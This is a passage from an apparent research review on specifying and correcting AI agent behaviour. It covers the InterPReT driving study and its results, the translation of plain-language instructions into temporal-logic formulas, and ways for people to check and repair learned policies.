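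1. A language model reads all the instructions so far and lists the quantities that matter, such as the sharpness of the next corner.
2. It describes in English how these quantities should affect steering, gas and brakes, and then writes the description as a program. The program contains numbers that training can adjust.
3. Training fits these numbers to the user's demonstrations, by making the program's actions as close as possible to the recorded ones.
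4. The user reads the English description, watches the agent drive from any starting point, and adds or removes instructions and demonstrations.

Suppose the program sets the gas in proportion to the difference between a desired speed and the current speed. If the desired speed is 60, the current speed is 40 and the learned factor is 0.01, the gas is 0.2. The instructions determine that the gas depends on this difference, and the demonstrations determine the factor. The program doesn't use most other quantities to set the gas, so the agent can't learn accidental links between them and the user's driving.

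Zhu and colleagues tested this on a racing game with 34 people, 29 of whom had little or no experience developing AI. Half used InterPReT, and the other half gave only demonstrations, which trained an ordinary neural network. Everyone could test the agent as often as they liked and decide when to stop.

| Hypothesis about InterPReT | Result | Confirmed? |
|---|---|---|
| needs fewer demonstrations for similar performance | 5,455 against 9,699 | yes |
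| drives better on unseen tracks | average speed 8.1 higher | yes |
| drives better from unusual starting points | 8.5 higher | yes |
| drives better when its actions are disturbed | 11.0 higher | yes |
| users think it drives better | on the training track, but not on new ones | partly |
| is no less usable | usability score 27.8 in both groups | yes |

The numbers in the first row are presumably time steps, which at the game's 25 steps per second would be about 3.6 and 6.5 minutes of recorded driving. "Similar performance" means that the average speeds on the training track under normal conditions (51.5 and 49.6) were equivalent within a margin of 9, which is fairly wide.

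The users' instructions and the program's structure both contributed to the advantage. Zhu and colleagues tested whether the language model's existing knowledge of driving could explain it instead by having the model write a program without any instructions, and the resulting agents drove worse. Agents also drove worse when the model used the instructions only to choose inputs for an ordinary neural network.

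The method is seriously limited in correcting faults because training sets all the adjustable numbers from the demonstrations and gives every demonstration equal weight. If a user says "go fast" but drives slowly, the agent learns that this speed is fast. Similarly, an instruction to stop at red lights could give the program a part that responds to them, but if the user runs red lights in the demonstrations, training would fit that part to the violations.

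The English description wouldn't reveal this, because the language model writes it before training, so it covers the program's structure and some constants but not the learned numbers. Each new instruction also makes the model rewrite the program and train it again, so InterPReT isn't "manipulable" in the 2019 sense. The description did give some users terms to use in their instructions. After reading that the agent recognised sharp corners by a quantity called "border", one user told it to accelerate when "border" was below 0.4.

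### Joining formal rules and plain language

A formula has one meaning, which a planner can follow and a program can check, but people can't reliably tell what formal rules permit. Siu and colleagues therefore recommend that researchers stop claiming that such rules are inherently interpretable. Plain language, by contrast, can have more than one meaning. Greenman and colleagues asked students to write a formula for "Blue will turn on", meaning that the blue light is on now or later. Some students reasonably took it to mean that the light is off now and comes on later.

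A language model can translate between instructions and formulas. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026) describes several systems that do this, including SELP, which produces several formulas for the same instruction and chooses among them by vote. Voting removes occasional errors, but if the instruction is easy to misread, most of the formulas may contain the same mistake. The overview also cites a case study in which GPT-5 usually wrote formal models with correct syntax, but whether the models had the right meaning remained unresolved.

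*Scaling Trusted Autonomy* (2026), a dissertation on verifiable robots, tested translation and planning on 150 instructions in five real environments. The system did worse when instructions left a preference unstated. If someone asks for a cup and means a clean one, the robot can translate this as "any cup", make a plan that provably satisfies the formula, and bring a dirty one. Checking the plan against the formula can't reveal the error, so a person has to check the formula against what they meant. Translating the formula back into English may help, but the people in Siu and colleagues' study did no better with English text.

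Examples avoid some of this difficulty, because a person can judge a single run without reading the rule. In *Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries* (2026), the user labels runs as acceptable or not and answers questions in plain language when able to. Each label removes every candidate formula that disagrees with it. For the headlight and the door, the last two runs in the earlier table are enough to separate the three readings:

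- If only the run in which the door opens is acceptable, the user means the ordinary "until".
- If both are acceptable, the user means the weak version.
- If neither is acceptable, the user means the exclusive version.

However, one mistaken label would remove the right formula, so the method depends on a teacher who knows what the rule should be. Some indirect evidence suggests that people can make such judgements. In the later survey by Greenman and colleagues, deciding whether a run satisfied a formula was easier for every group than reading or writing formulas. Students trained in the logic made errors in 2 to 3% of cases and researchers in 8%, but beginners did so in 20 to 27%. Judging a run against one's own wishes should be easier still, since it requires no formula.

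A simulated preview shows the operator what the agent would do after an edit, for instance by putting its old and new routes side by side on many maps. The evidence that previews help people is weak. Zhu and colleagues found that agents' average speed rose by about 1.2 points with each additional policy a user trained, but both groups could watch test runs, so the study doesn't isolate the benefit of watching. A preview can also miss errors if the chosen maps don't expose them. For example, the learned driving table that requires a green light would look correct on every road with a traffic light.

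### Repairing a learned automaton

There seems to be no published study in which independent operators found and repaired a fault in an automaton learned from demonstrations. Siu and colleagues' participants looked for faults but did not correct them. Paleja and colleagues' participants edited a policy in the form of a small tree with no known fault. The users of InterPReT added sentences and recordings to improve agents they themselves had taught.

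In a direct test, researchers would give a faulty table to people who had not designed the task. They would record separately whether participants found the wrong entry, whether they edited it correctly, and, if not, whether they noticed. The test would also need a second group to correct the same agent by recording new demonstrations. Araki and colleagues' comparison between editing and retraining includes the computer's training time but not the time a person needs to understand the table.
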